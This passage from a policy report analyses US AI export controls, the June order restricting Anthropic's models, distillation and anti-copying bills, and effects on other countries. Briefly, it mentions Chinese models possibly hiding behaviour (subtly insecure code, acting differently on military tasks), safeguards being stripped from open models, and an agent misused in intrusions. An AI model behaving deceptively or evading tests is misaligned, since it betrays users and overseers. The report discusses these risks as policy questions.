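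A listing would have made the order fairer and more predictable, because Anthropic's competitors would have had to meet the same standard. But it wouldn't have solved the main legal problem, because listing a model establishes that it is controlled, not that it is exported when it answers a question. The old entry, for example, left access through an API unrestricted.

The government could also have considered sanctions, which fall outside export law. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so they come closer than export controls to regulating the use of a model. But the law that authorizes them protects trade in "informational materials", and Fable 5's answers arguably qualify. The company Legion Legaltech made that argument when it sued over the order on June 23.

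#### How do legal experts judge the order?

Harvard Law Review calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. Rozenshtein calls it plausible on its face but also doubts that remote use of a model is an export, so the two disagree less than their descriptions suggest. He wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he couldn't consider its odd reliance on the military-intelligence rule. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) likewise describes the order as stretching technology-transfer laws to cover mere use.

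A court might still have sided with the government. Forecast International notes that judges tend to defer to it on national security. Congress has also exempted export controls from much of the law usually used to challenge agency decisions, so a plaintiff mostly has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It would also have been awkward for Anthropic that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written earlier that month that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, though he also wanted protection against arbitrary decisions.

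Commerce probably had the power to stop Anthropic from sending the weights abroad, but probably not to ban every foreigner from asking the models questions. It could still impose that ban for 18 days because the letter took effect at once and the penalties for ignoring it were severe, and a company may obey even when punishment is unlikely if that punishment could ruin it.

### How do models compare with chips?

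Models differ from chips in ways that make some controls harder and others easier. The comparison depends on whether a customer gets the weights or only a service:

| | AI chips | Model weights | Model sold as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by serial number | No, because a copy leaves the original in place | They can count accounts, but not be sure who is behind them |
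| Cost of another copy | Tens of thousands of dollars | Almost nothing | The user gets no copy |
| How soon do rivals match it? | Years | Months | Months |
| Can the supplier take it back? | Rarely | No | Yes, within hours |

The biggest difference between chips and models is that models are easy to copy. The November rule's limit of 760 H100s would fill 95 standard servers weighing about 12 tonnes in total. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, so they would fit on a single hard drive, and a fast office connection of 10 gigabits per second could send them abroad in less than 40 minutes. Inspectors can notice that 50,000 chips are missing from a warehouse, but someone who steals a model's weights by copying them leaves the original file in place.

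Chip controls give some protection even after a model's weights leak. Holding Kimi K3 in memory would take at least 35 H100s, or five servers. A spy agency could easily get five servers, but a company serving millions of customers would need far more. Chip controls can therefore limit how widely a country uses a stolen model, but they do little to prevent the most dangerous uses.

Closed AI services are easier to control than chips in one respect, because the developer can withdraw access after release. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in one night, whereas the Commerce Department can't recover the chips it suspects Megaspeed of diverting. The government can have access withdrawn again whenever it likes, as long as the developer is within its reach and hasn't given anyone the weights. R Street's argument that export controls work only where there is something physical to track holds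 for weights but overlooks this advantage of closed services.

That power doesn't last long for any one model, because rivals catch up. Less than five months after the order, anyone could download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did about as well as Mythos 5 in the British tests of simulated attacks. Even if the United States had denied every foreigner access to Mythos 5, it would have kept that particular ability from them only until the autumn. The leading Chinese chips, by contrast, are still years behind Nvidia's.

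#### Should it matter what else is available?

Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two ways to decide which models to control. A government can control only models that let an enemy do something it couldn't already do with other tools, which is the test Anthropic uses in its defense. Or it can control any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too.

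The second approach is easier to administer, because officials can test one model without knowing what every developer in the world offers. It also guards against acting too late, since nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. But almost every leading model can do something dangerous, so the government would have to control nearly all of them or choose among them on other grounds. In its June order, for example, Commerce restricted Anthropic's models but left GPT-5.5 on sale, and it has published no standard that explains the difference.

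### What happened to the controls on encryption software?

The United States has tried once before to control software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s, it treated strong encryption as a weapon. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. American companies could generally export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so an eavesdropper would have to try up to that many keys to read a message. The government set the limit low enough for American spy agencies to do this.

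Ordinary computers soon became fast enough to break 40-bit keys. In 1995, a French researcher found one in eight days with about 120 computers. The government later allowed 56-bit keys under certain conditions, which made the search about 65,000 (2^16) times longer. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. By then, exportable American products offered only weak protection.

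The controls also failed to keep strong encryption inside the country. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP, which quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but never charged him. The rules didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its code in books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

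#### Code as free speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 because he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in his favor. They held that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing system gave officials too much power to suppress it. The court withdrew this opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

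These cases give real protection to a researcher who publishes a training method or its code, but it is much less clear that they protect weights, which are trillions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. A court might see weights as closer to a machine. But anyone who wants to publish them could argue that other researchers study and build on them, much as Bernstein argued about his program. An attempt to control open-weight models would probably lead to a lawsuit over this question.

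The Fable 5 case is different again, because Anthropic wasn't trying to publish anything. A free speech claim would have to be about the model's answers or customers' right to receive them. The 1990s cases offer little guidance on either.

#### Why the government gave up

In January 2000, the government allowed companies to sell encryption products of any strength to private customers in most countries after a single technical review. People who posted source code publicly only had to notify officials. The lawsuits contributed to this decision, but American companies had also complained for years that they were losing sales. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

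In his 1996 order on encryption, President Clinton stated that exports could harm national security even if similar products were available abroad. This was Hoefer's second approach, and it lasted about three years. Controlling American products made little sense once foreign customers could buy equivalents elsewhere.

One talented programmer could write a strong encryption program, whereas training a frontier AI model takes thousands of scarce chips, so few companies can do it. That scarcity is also why controls on chips have had some effect. But when one of those companies publishes its model's weights, anyone can get the model, as with PGP. Controls on closed American models can therefore delay others only until a competitor publishes something as good.

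The encryption controls also did harm long after they ended. Websites and browsers kept the old export-strength settings so that they would work with older software. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force many of them to use those settings and then read the supposedly secure traffic. The victims included Americans, whom the controls had been meant to protect. The order on Mythos 5 did similar harm on a smaller scale. Security teams in the United States and allied countries were using the model to find flaws in their own systems, and they had to work without it for two weeks.

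## Are fears of model copying leading to protectionism?

Fears of copying have led to some protectionist proposals in the United States but, as of early December 2026, no protectionist law. The government has responded with a policy memo, diplomatic warnings and threats of sanctions, none of which keeps Chinese models out of the American market. Some proposals would punish companies that use fraudulent accounts, and there is a reasonable security case for doing so. Others would exclude Chinese models and American software built on them, which would protect American sellers from cheaper competitors but do little to stop copying.

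### What has the government done so far?

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, set out the administration's policy in a memo on April 23, 2026. According to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), he accused foreign companies, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He called for agencies and developers to share information and coordinate their defenses, and said the government would explore ways to hold the companies accountable. He also acknowledged that legitimate distillation is essential to the industry. The memo guides federal agencies but creates no new offense or penalty.

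By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly begun sharing information about suspected copiers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023 to work on safety. The State Department also told American embassies to raise the issue with other governments, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 in April, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it.

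The administration can put Chinese developers on the Entity List without Congress. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By mid-October it had listed no one for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). In November it listed an Alibaba subsidiary suspected of involvement in chip diversion.

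| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kratsios memo | Executive policy since April, not a law |
| Information sharing among US developers | Voluntary, under way since about April |
| H.R. 8283, penalties for foreign copiers | Has committee approval, not law |
| Entity List for copying | No listings as of mid-October |
| Federal guidance on preventing distillation | Bill proposed in October |
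| Promotion of American open models | Bill before Congress since at least September |
| Pentagon ban on many Chinese models | In the Senate committee's defense bill, not law |
| China FIREWALL Act, a ban across the federal government | Bill introduced in October |
| House chairs' report on Chinese models | Recommendations only |

President Trump also threatened in July to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), but he has not done so.

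### What is the case for action?

Copying lets a competitor avoid some of the cost of research. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model and sells 100 trillion tokens before the model is out of date. To recover the money, it has to charge $10 per million tokens on top of its running costs. A copier that got a similar model for $50 million would need to charge only 50 cents on top of its own. If this happened often, companies would have less reason to pay for research. One sponsor of the October bill made this argument to Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*), saying that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

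The example exaggerates what copiers save, because they still need a good base model. Chinese prices are also low for other reasons, including efficient designs and, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), state support for companies that are losing a lot of money.

FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the bill, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls. A Chinese developer can't buy the best American chips, but it can train on answers from a model that needed them. That is true, though the benefit is probably less than four months of progress.

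Supporters also worry about safety, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. Hansen argues that preventing copying would give American developers more time to make their models safe. But the House committee says anyone can strip the safeguards from a published Chinese model for a few thousand dollars of compute. Chinese developers would still publish powerful models even if they stopped copying, so a rule against copying addresses only part of this danger.

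### Why do critics suspect protectionism?

Critics say that the government risks turning an ordinary technique into an offense. In his essay "The Distillation Panic", Nathan Lambert says that every AI laboratory uses distillation. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, draws on that essay and argues that nobody could enforce a ban, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He adds that even a ban that worked would artificially protect two or three leading laboratories and harm every other developer. He still wants the United States to sanction Chinese companies that commit fraud on an industrial scale.

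The American companies accusing Chinese firms of copying their models also have a financial interest in the complaint. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worry that Chinese copies will be less safe and will take customers by undercutting American prices. Only the first worry is about security. The companies' financial interest is a reason to check their evidence but not to dismiss it, because the complaint could still be true.

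Fudan University's analysis makes the broadest charge of protectionism. It concludes that American companies want the government to protect their existing position, and that Washington is using security as a pretext to hold back competitors. But it concedes that cheap copying turns a huge research investment into a disadvantage, which is the main argument for the bill. The disagreement is about whether losing customers to a copier is a harm or just competition, which depends a lot on how the copier got the data.

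The analysis also accuses Americans of a double standard. Its examples vary in strength, but they do make the moral outrage over copying look selective. Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna, two early open models, were trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and nobody in Washington called that a threat. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries.

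Fudan's example of an American company copying a Chinese one is much weaker. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and admitted this only after developers found Kimi's name in the system's responses. Cursor should have been more open, but Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude to Chinese companies.

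Cursor's choice shows how useful Chinese models are to American companies. Airbnb and DoorDash use them too. The House committee found that no American open-weight model competes with them at the price and performance customers want. Restricting Chinese models would raise costs for American startups, including some that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Does H.R. 8283 target fraud or competition?

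The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would punish "model extraction attacks", defined as the unauthorized extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. In the version introduced in April, the copier must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
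- use fraudulent or unauthorized credentials
- break terms of service that forbid training other models on the outputs

The first two conditions mostly describe deception, but the last lets a private contract determine who faces federal penalties. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Export Controls and AI-Output Rules Pressure Chinese AI Developers* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their limits on training outside models with their outputs. Under the bill, such a change could expose a foreign customer to sanctions for something it had been free to do the day before.

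The bill also applies to companies outside China, because its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. A Canadian startup that used its real name but trained on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms could end up on a public list of attackers, while an American startup that did the same could not. Anthropic can sue an American company more easily than a Chinese one, which is a fair reason to treat them differently, but it can also sue a Canadian company. On this point the bill favors domestic companies more than the risk justifies. The committee amended the bill before approving it, so the final wording may differ.

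Critics have proposed a narrower rule that would apply only to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026). It would also protect safety research and open-source development. The rule would still cover the fake-account campaigns that Anthropic described in February. It would miss developers who buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale considers harder to stop in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). But the broader definition might miss them too, since these developers never query the model themselves.

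The critics also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each accusation. The bill lets officials infer copying from the volume and pattern of a company's queries and from how their timing matches the development of its model. Evidence from timing can be misleading, however. For example, the security agencies' September advisory linked DeepSeek's early models to several American models that came out after them.

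#### What would happen to a copier?

The bill would give the government 180 days to complete a first assessment identifying foreign copiers and the networks that supply them with accounts. The State Department would publish the list of copiers. If a company kept copying after the assessment, officials would vote on whether to add it to the Entity List. The president could block the property of any copier named in the assessment.

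The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would affect very few people and companies and cost $35 million through 2031. But even a few listings could affect a large share of the competition, because the September advisory accused only six Chinese developers, including the makers of most of the leading open-weight models.

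The two penalties would have very different effects on American customers. The Entity List restricts what a listed company can receive, so Americans may still use that company's products. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was added to the list in January 2025 and has since released some of the best open-weight models. Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to buy equipment but wouldn't directly shield OpenAI from DeepSeek's prices.

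Blocking sanctions would be closer to protectionism, because they forbid Americans to do business with the sanctioned company. An American startup could no longer pay for Moonshot's own service. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users of their open models to negotiate a separate license, and sanctions would rule that out too. It is less clear whether they would cover free downloads. If the aim is to stop fraud, the government could start by sanctioning the resellers of fake accounts, which the bill already covers, without affecting legitimate customers.

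#### Are better defenses enough?

Technical defenses are narrower still. In October, Anthropic said it had cut how much reasoning copiers could extract from its models by 90% to 99%, according to Zhou. Users can no longer edit the conversation history to draw out Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic now charges for some malicious requests even when they produce nothing useful. Anthropic reported that its detector wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate users. At that rate, the detector in the earlier example would flag about 1,000 ordinary customers for every 900 copiers, instead of about 10,000.

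David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, suggested that defenses like these make government action less urgent. But Anthropic itself acknowledges that copiers will move to services with weaker protection. Information sharing and the October bill on federal guidance could both help, without restricting anyone's access to Chinese models. Developers should share only evidence of fraud, though, because competitors that agree on which customers to refuse could also use the arrangement to keep out rivals.

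### Would excluding Chinese models make the United States safer?

On November 20, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs' 12 recommendations include barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The chairs compare the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace it.

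Preventing copying is a weak reason for these limits. American companies can run open-weight models on their own servers or rent them from American hosts such as Fireworks, often without paying the Chinese developer. American hosts would therefore lose customers under a ban, while Moonshot might lose very little. The ban also wouldn't stop Moonshot from collecting more of Claude's answers.

The chairs also point to cyberattacks. An attacker in South Korea reportedly broke into several large banks this autumn with a Chinese hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. But barring US government contractors from using the model in federal work would not prevent such attacks, because criminals could still download it.

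The risk of hidden behavior is a better argument for limits on Chinese models. A model could write subtly insecure code, or act differently when it recognizes a military task, and the chairs warn that ordinary tests may not detect this. A government agency has good reason to be cautious about a supplier that answers to a rival government. Congress was considering limits on this basis before the 2026 accusations. MeriTalk reported that lawmakers from both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025 to keep Chinese models out of federal agencies.

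The Pentagon ban in the Senate committee's defense bill fits that concern reasonably well, but it is broad. It names ten Chinese developers and covers "derivative models", including any substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning or distillation. Cursor probably could not sell Composer 2 to the Pentagon, although it says only about a quarter of the compute behind the model came from Kimi. An American company that trained its own model mainly on DeepSeek's answers could have the same problem. The full House and a Senate committee have each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, but it was not yet law in early December.

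The China FIREWALL Act would extend this approach to the whole federal government and to software that relies on restricted models. Many companies sell the same product to the government and private customers. They may drop Chinese models rather than maintain two versions, so a limit on government purchases could reduce competition in the private market too.

A narrower rule would depend on what the model does. A contractor that uses a Chinese model to sort restaurant reviews poses much less risk than one that uses it to control a power station. The chairs recommend tools that would help make this distinction, such as systematic testing and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Excluding Chinese models from the most sensitive systems would still be sensible, since tests can miss hidden behavior, but excluding them for every contractor and task is much harder to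 justify.

The chairs and some other lawmakers also want to promote American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would do this and publicize the risks of Chinese models. In the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the committees say they examined whether US strategy keeps Americans from having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Government support for American models would favor domestic companies, but customers could still choose a Chinese model. This would harm competition much less than a ban, if the warnings about Chinese models were accurate.

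The chip controls may currently protect American AI companies more than any measure against copying. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes notes that slower Chinese releases could give American developers more time to keep professional customers. This benefit doesn't prove the controls are protectionist, since they would have the same effect if officials cared only about security.

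### What does China restrict?

Beijing has called the American accusations baseless and the threats of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW. China's Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures in September but didn't say what they would be. The House committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. Such limits would hurt American startups that count on the next Kimi or DeepSeek release, though they could keep using any weights they had already downloaded.

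China's market is largely closed to American models. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register with the internet regulator, and many must also pass a security assessment that covers political content. The regulator has approved hundreds of Chinese services but is not known to have approved any American model. Apple turned to Alibaba for the AI features on iPhones in China. OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to serve the country, so they might not enter even if Beijing allowed it.

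These rules look protectionist by the same test. Censorship is probably their main purpose, but they also shield Alibaba, DeepSeek and others from foreign competitors. They affect far more customers than the American proposals, most of which concern government work. China's rules are a reason to doubt its complaints about American protectionism, but they don't make the American proposals any better.

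The Chinese government also tries to keep technology and skilled people in the country. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of controlled exports, which gave the government a say in the sale of TikTok's American business. In January 2026 the Ministry of Commerce began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese export law. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

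Chinese officials also have security reasons for these limits, since a researcher abroad could reveal secrets or face pressure from a foreign government. But telling researchers to stay in China affects many who know no secrets, and it makes it harder for Chinese companies to hire people who want to travel or to work abroad later.

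## How do the controls affect countries other than the United States and China?

The controls have cost suppliers such as the Netherlands and South Korea some Chinese business, but the AI boom has brought them many other customers. Malaysia and other countries that host data centers could lose more, because the November 2026 rule targets the Chinese tenants who helped pay for those centers. Countries that mainly buy AI from abroad depend on American decisions they have little influence over, as Europeans found when they lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

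### What do the suppliers gain and lose?

The Dutch government blocks sales of ASML's most advanced lithography machines to China and has required licenses for some older ones since 2023. China still accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024, partly because of stockpiling. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, but differences between national rules can help its companies. For example, Tokyo Electron can still sell China etching machines that its American competitor Lam Research can't.

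South Korea's Samsung and SK hynix lost Chinese customers for high-bandwidth memory, though they have little trouble finding other buyers while it is scarce. The controls threaten them more through their factories in China, which make ordinary memory with American equipment. In 2025 the United States replaced its open-ended permission to supply those factories with annual approvals. Taiwan's TSMC lost Huawei, which had provided about 14% of its revenue in 2019, but growth in orders from Nvidia and others has far exceeded that loss.

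These countries have some bargaining power because the United States can't make advanced chips without them. Using that power would be risky, since their companies also rely on American technology. ASML, for example, gets the light sources for its best machines from a factory in San Diego.

### What has happened to data center projects in Southeast Asia?

Southeast Asian governments have tried to do business with both the United States and China. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes this neutrality as part of the region's appeal to investors. Malaysia benefited greatly, with approved data center investment rising from 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021 to 95.8 billion (about $23 billion) in the first half of 2026, or 44% of all the investment it approved. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports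 an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market.

Lenders pulled back before the new rule came out. On November 13, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had stalled because of the Megaspeed scandal and the controls they expected to follow. One said no one will lend to a company once the United States starts investigating it. YTL Power, whose data center business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value that week.

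In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, Harith Mustaffa (2026) quotes a source in Shanghai who had managed a Malaysian project. After the rule, the source said that up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one person's guess, and some of the capacity might never have been built anyway. The same source said operators had reserved electricity for Chinese customers they didn't yet have, because locking in the price could be worth more than the penalty for not using the power.

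Malaysian approvals had also slowed before the scandal, from an average of 47.9 billion ringgit in each of the first two quarters of 2026 to 27.7 billion in the third. A few large projects can easily change a quarter's total, but the slowdown means that the controls may not be the only cause of any decline in late 2026.

American companies could take over some of the Chinese tenants' space, because the rule lets those that qualify import chips without a license. But in November President Trump also announced a plan to restrict American companies from building data centers abroad. Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) reports Kenanga Research's estimate that this could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity. Kenanga expects most American capacity to stay abroad, partly because some services have to be near their users and the United States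 is short of power.

### How have the host governments responded?

Malaysia said it would make sure all 117 of its approved data center projects complied with US AI chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). After the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, Malaysia also told data center operators not to serve them.

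Malaysia can't easily find smuggled chips by itself because it doesn't require a license to import AI chips or make data centers disclose who uses them. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country. In December it asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, AsiaOne reported in *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). Singapore's authorities complained that they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

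Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. The American condition seems to be separate from the November rule, which covers chips entering Malaysia.

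Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country could help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Singapore also wants "trusted access" to chips for legitimate businesses, and CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports that the two governments will continue talks on this.

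Brazil is the only Latin American country on the list. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) says the license requirement could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government plans to buy, as well as private data centers that Brazil is encouraging through the Redata program. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) suggests that Washington's most likely concern is a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a large data center.

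BIS hasn't published its evidence against each country, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. So a government that wants to get off the list doesn't know what it would have to change. This uncertainty also matters for Thailand and Indonesia, which might otherwise have attracted customers leaving Malaysia.

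### What did others do after losing Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), from the University of Surrey in Britain, reports that businesses that had built the two models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks when Anthropic switched the models off. Customers who reached the models through large cloud companies also lost access, and most had no contractual remedy. The paper describes a scramble to find other suppliers. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

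The outage's effect on government policy is harder to judge, because most of the large national AI programs predate it. The European Union announced its €200 billion InvestAI program in February 2025, and Britain set up its Sovereign AI Unit the same year. The outage gave supporters of these programs a better argument for them.

### Do countries need the best models to defend themselves?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defense. Attackers already use these models. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to try to break into about 30 organizations. The agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though only a few of the attempts succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that in 18 months the best public models went from making almost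 no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt.

The same abilities help defenders. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it.

If the US government withdraws a model, a hospital or power company abroad loses it at once. Attackers can still use fake accounts, find ways around another model's safeguards, or download an open-weight model. A country could therefore lose a defensive tool without becoming safer from attack.

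This is a convincing argument against suddenly banning all foreign users, but it doesn't show that every country needs the newest model. Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger prospective rather than immediate. The attacks they describe relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords. They think a poorer country would almost certainly get more protection from spending on basic security than from spending the same amount on training models. Much routine defensive work, such as sorting through security logs, doesn't need a frontier model.

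Having the best model matters most for finding security flaws that nobody knows about. Attackers with a stronger model than defenders may find some of these flaws first, so even a lag of a few months could harm defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that much of the evidence about real attacks comes from Anthropic's account of how criminals and spies misused its product.

### What can a middle power afford?

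Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that countries with little or no AI industry can't realistically train frontier models, but can afford more limited forms of control:

| Option | What the country gets | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running models at home | Its own data centers, with open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control of data | Legal power to inspect AI systems and protect the data they use | Modest, mostly legal and administrative |
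| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model |
| Testing and skills | Staff who can evaluate, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

None of these options gives a country complete independence. According to the think tank CNAS, about 70% of national AI projects involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds its own data center to avoid American cloud companies usually fills it with American chips.

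Even a rich country like Britain has limited options. Its public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (billion billion operations per second) within a year of a January 2025 plan. But its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws only about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain also has an AI Security Institute and a consortium building a national open-weight model, but it lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

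India focuses less on matching the best models. Its government supports models such as Sarvam, which are trained on Indian languages for use in health and education. These models serve people whom foreign developers may neglect, though India still depends on foreign chips and capital.

### Which strategy gives the best protection?

A government that fears losing American models can try to build its own, run other countries' open-weight models, or negotiate guaranteed access. These strategies differ greatly in cost and speed:

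| Strategy | Cost | Time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building frontier models | Tens of billions of dollars, with constant reinvestment | Years | Foreign chips, and competitors that keep improving |
| Running open-weight models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Months, if chips are available | Developers may stop publishing their best models |
| Negotiating access | Little money, but often political conditions | Weeks to years | Washington can change its mind |

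#### Building national compute and models

Europe plans to build large computing centers called gigafactories. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski described a plan for four or five, with about 100,000 processors each. By November the plan had grown to seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026).

If all seven are the size originally planned, they will have about 700,000 chips in total. That is only about a quarter more than the 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single American data center complex, and equals about six weeks of Nvidia's production in 2026. World AI compute is growing so fast that a fixed set of chips loses about 70% of its share of the total every year, so Europe would have to keep buying chips to maintain its share.

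European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, but the extra expense is small compared with the cost of the centers themselves. Seven such centers would draw about one gigawatt. At illustrative prices of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 16 in Europe, that electricity would cost about $700 million a year more in Europe. The centers would cost about €6 billion a year, spread over five years.

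A single gigafactory would have enough compute to train a model that was recently at the frontier. Running at 40% of their top speed, 100,000 H100s would take less than three weeks to match Epoch AI's rough estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5. But developers also need compute for experiments, and European companies and universities will have to share the gigafactories. Developers also need expertise that money can't quickly buy, as the French company Mistral's lag behind Chinese developers suggests.

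Europe could afford to build older models fairly easily, but would find it much harder to keep up with new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, while the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year. At those rates, matching an $800 million model would cost about $100 million after two years, but a new frontier model would cost $4.6 billion to $9.8 billion.

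#### Relying on open-weight models

Running a good open-weight model is far cheaper. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which would cost about $2.6 million at $40,000 each. A government that wanted 100 such systems would spend about $256 million on chips, plus buildings, power and staff.

These models are also better substitutes than they were when Woodward and Rogoyski judged the gap in cyber abilities to be substantial. They based that judgment on tests of Kimi K3, before K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5. A European security team that lost access to Mythos 5 in June and never regained it could therefore have replaced it in November, though newer American models were more capable by then.

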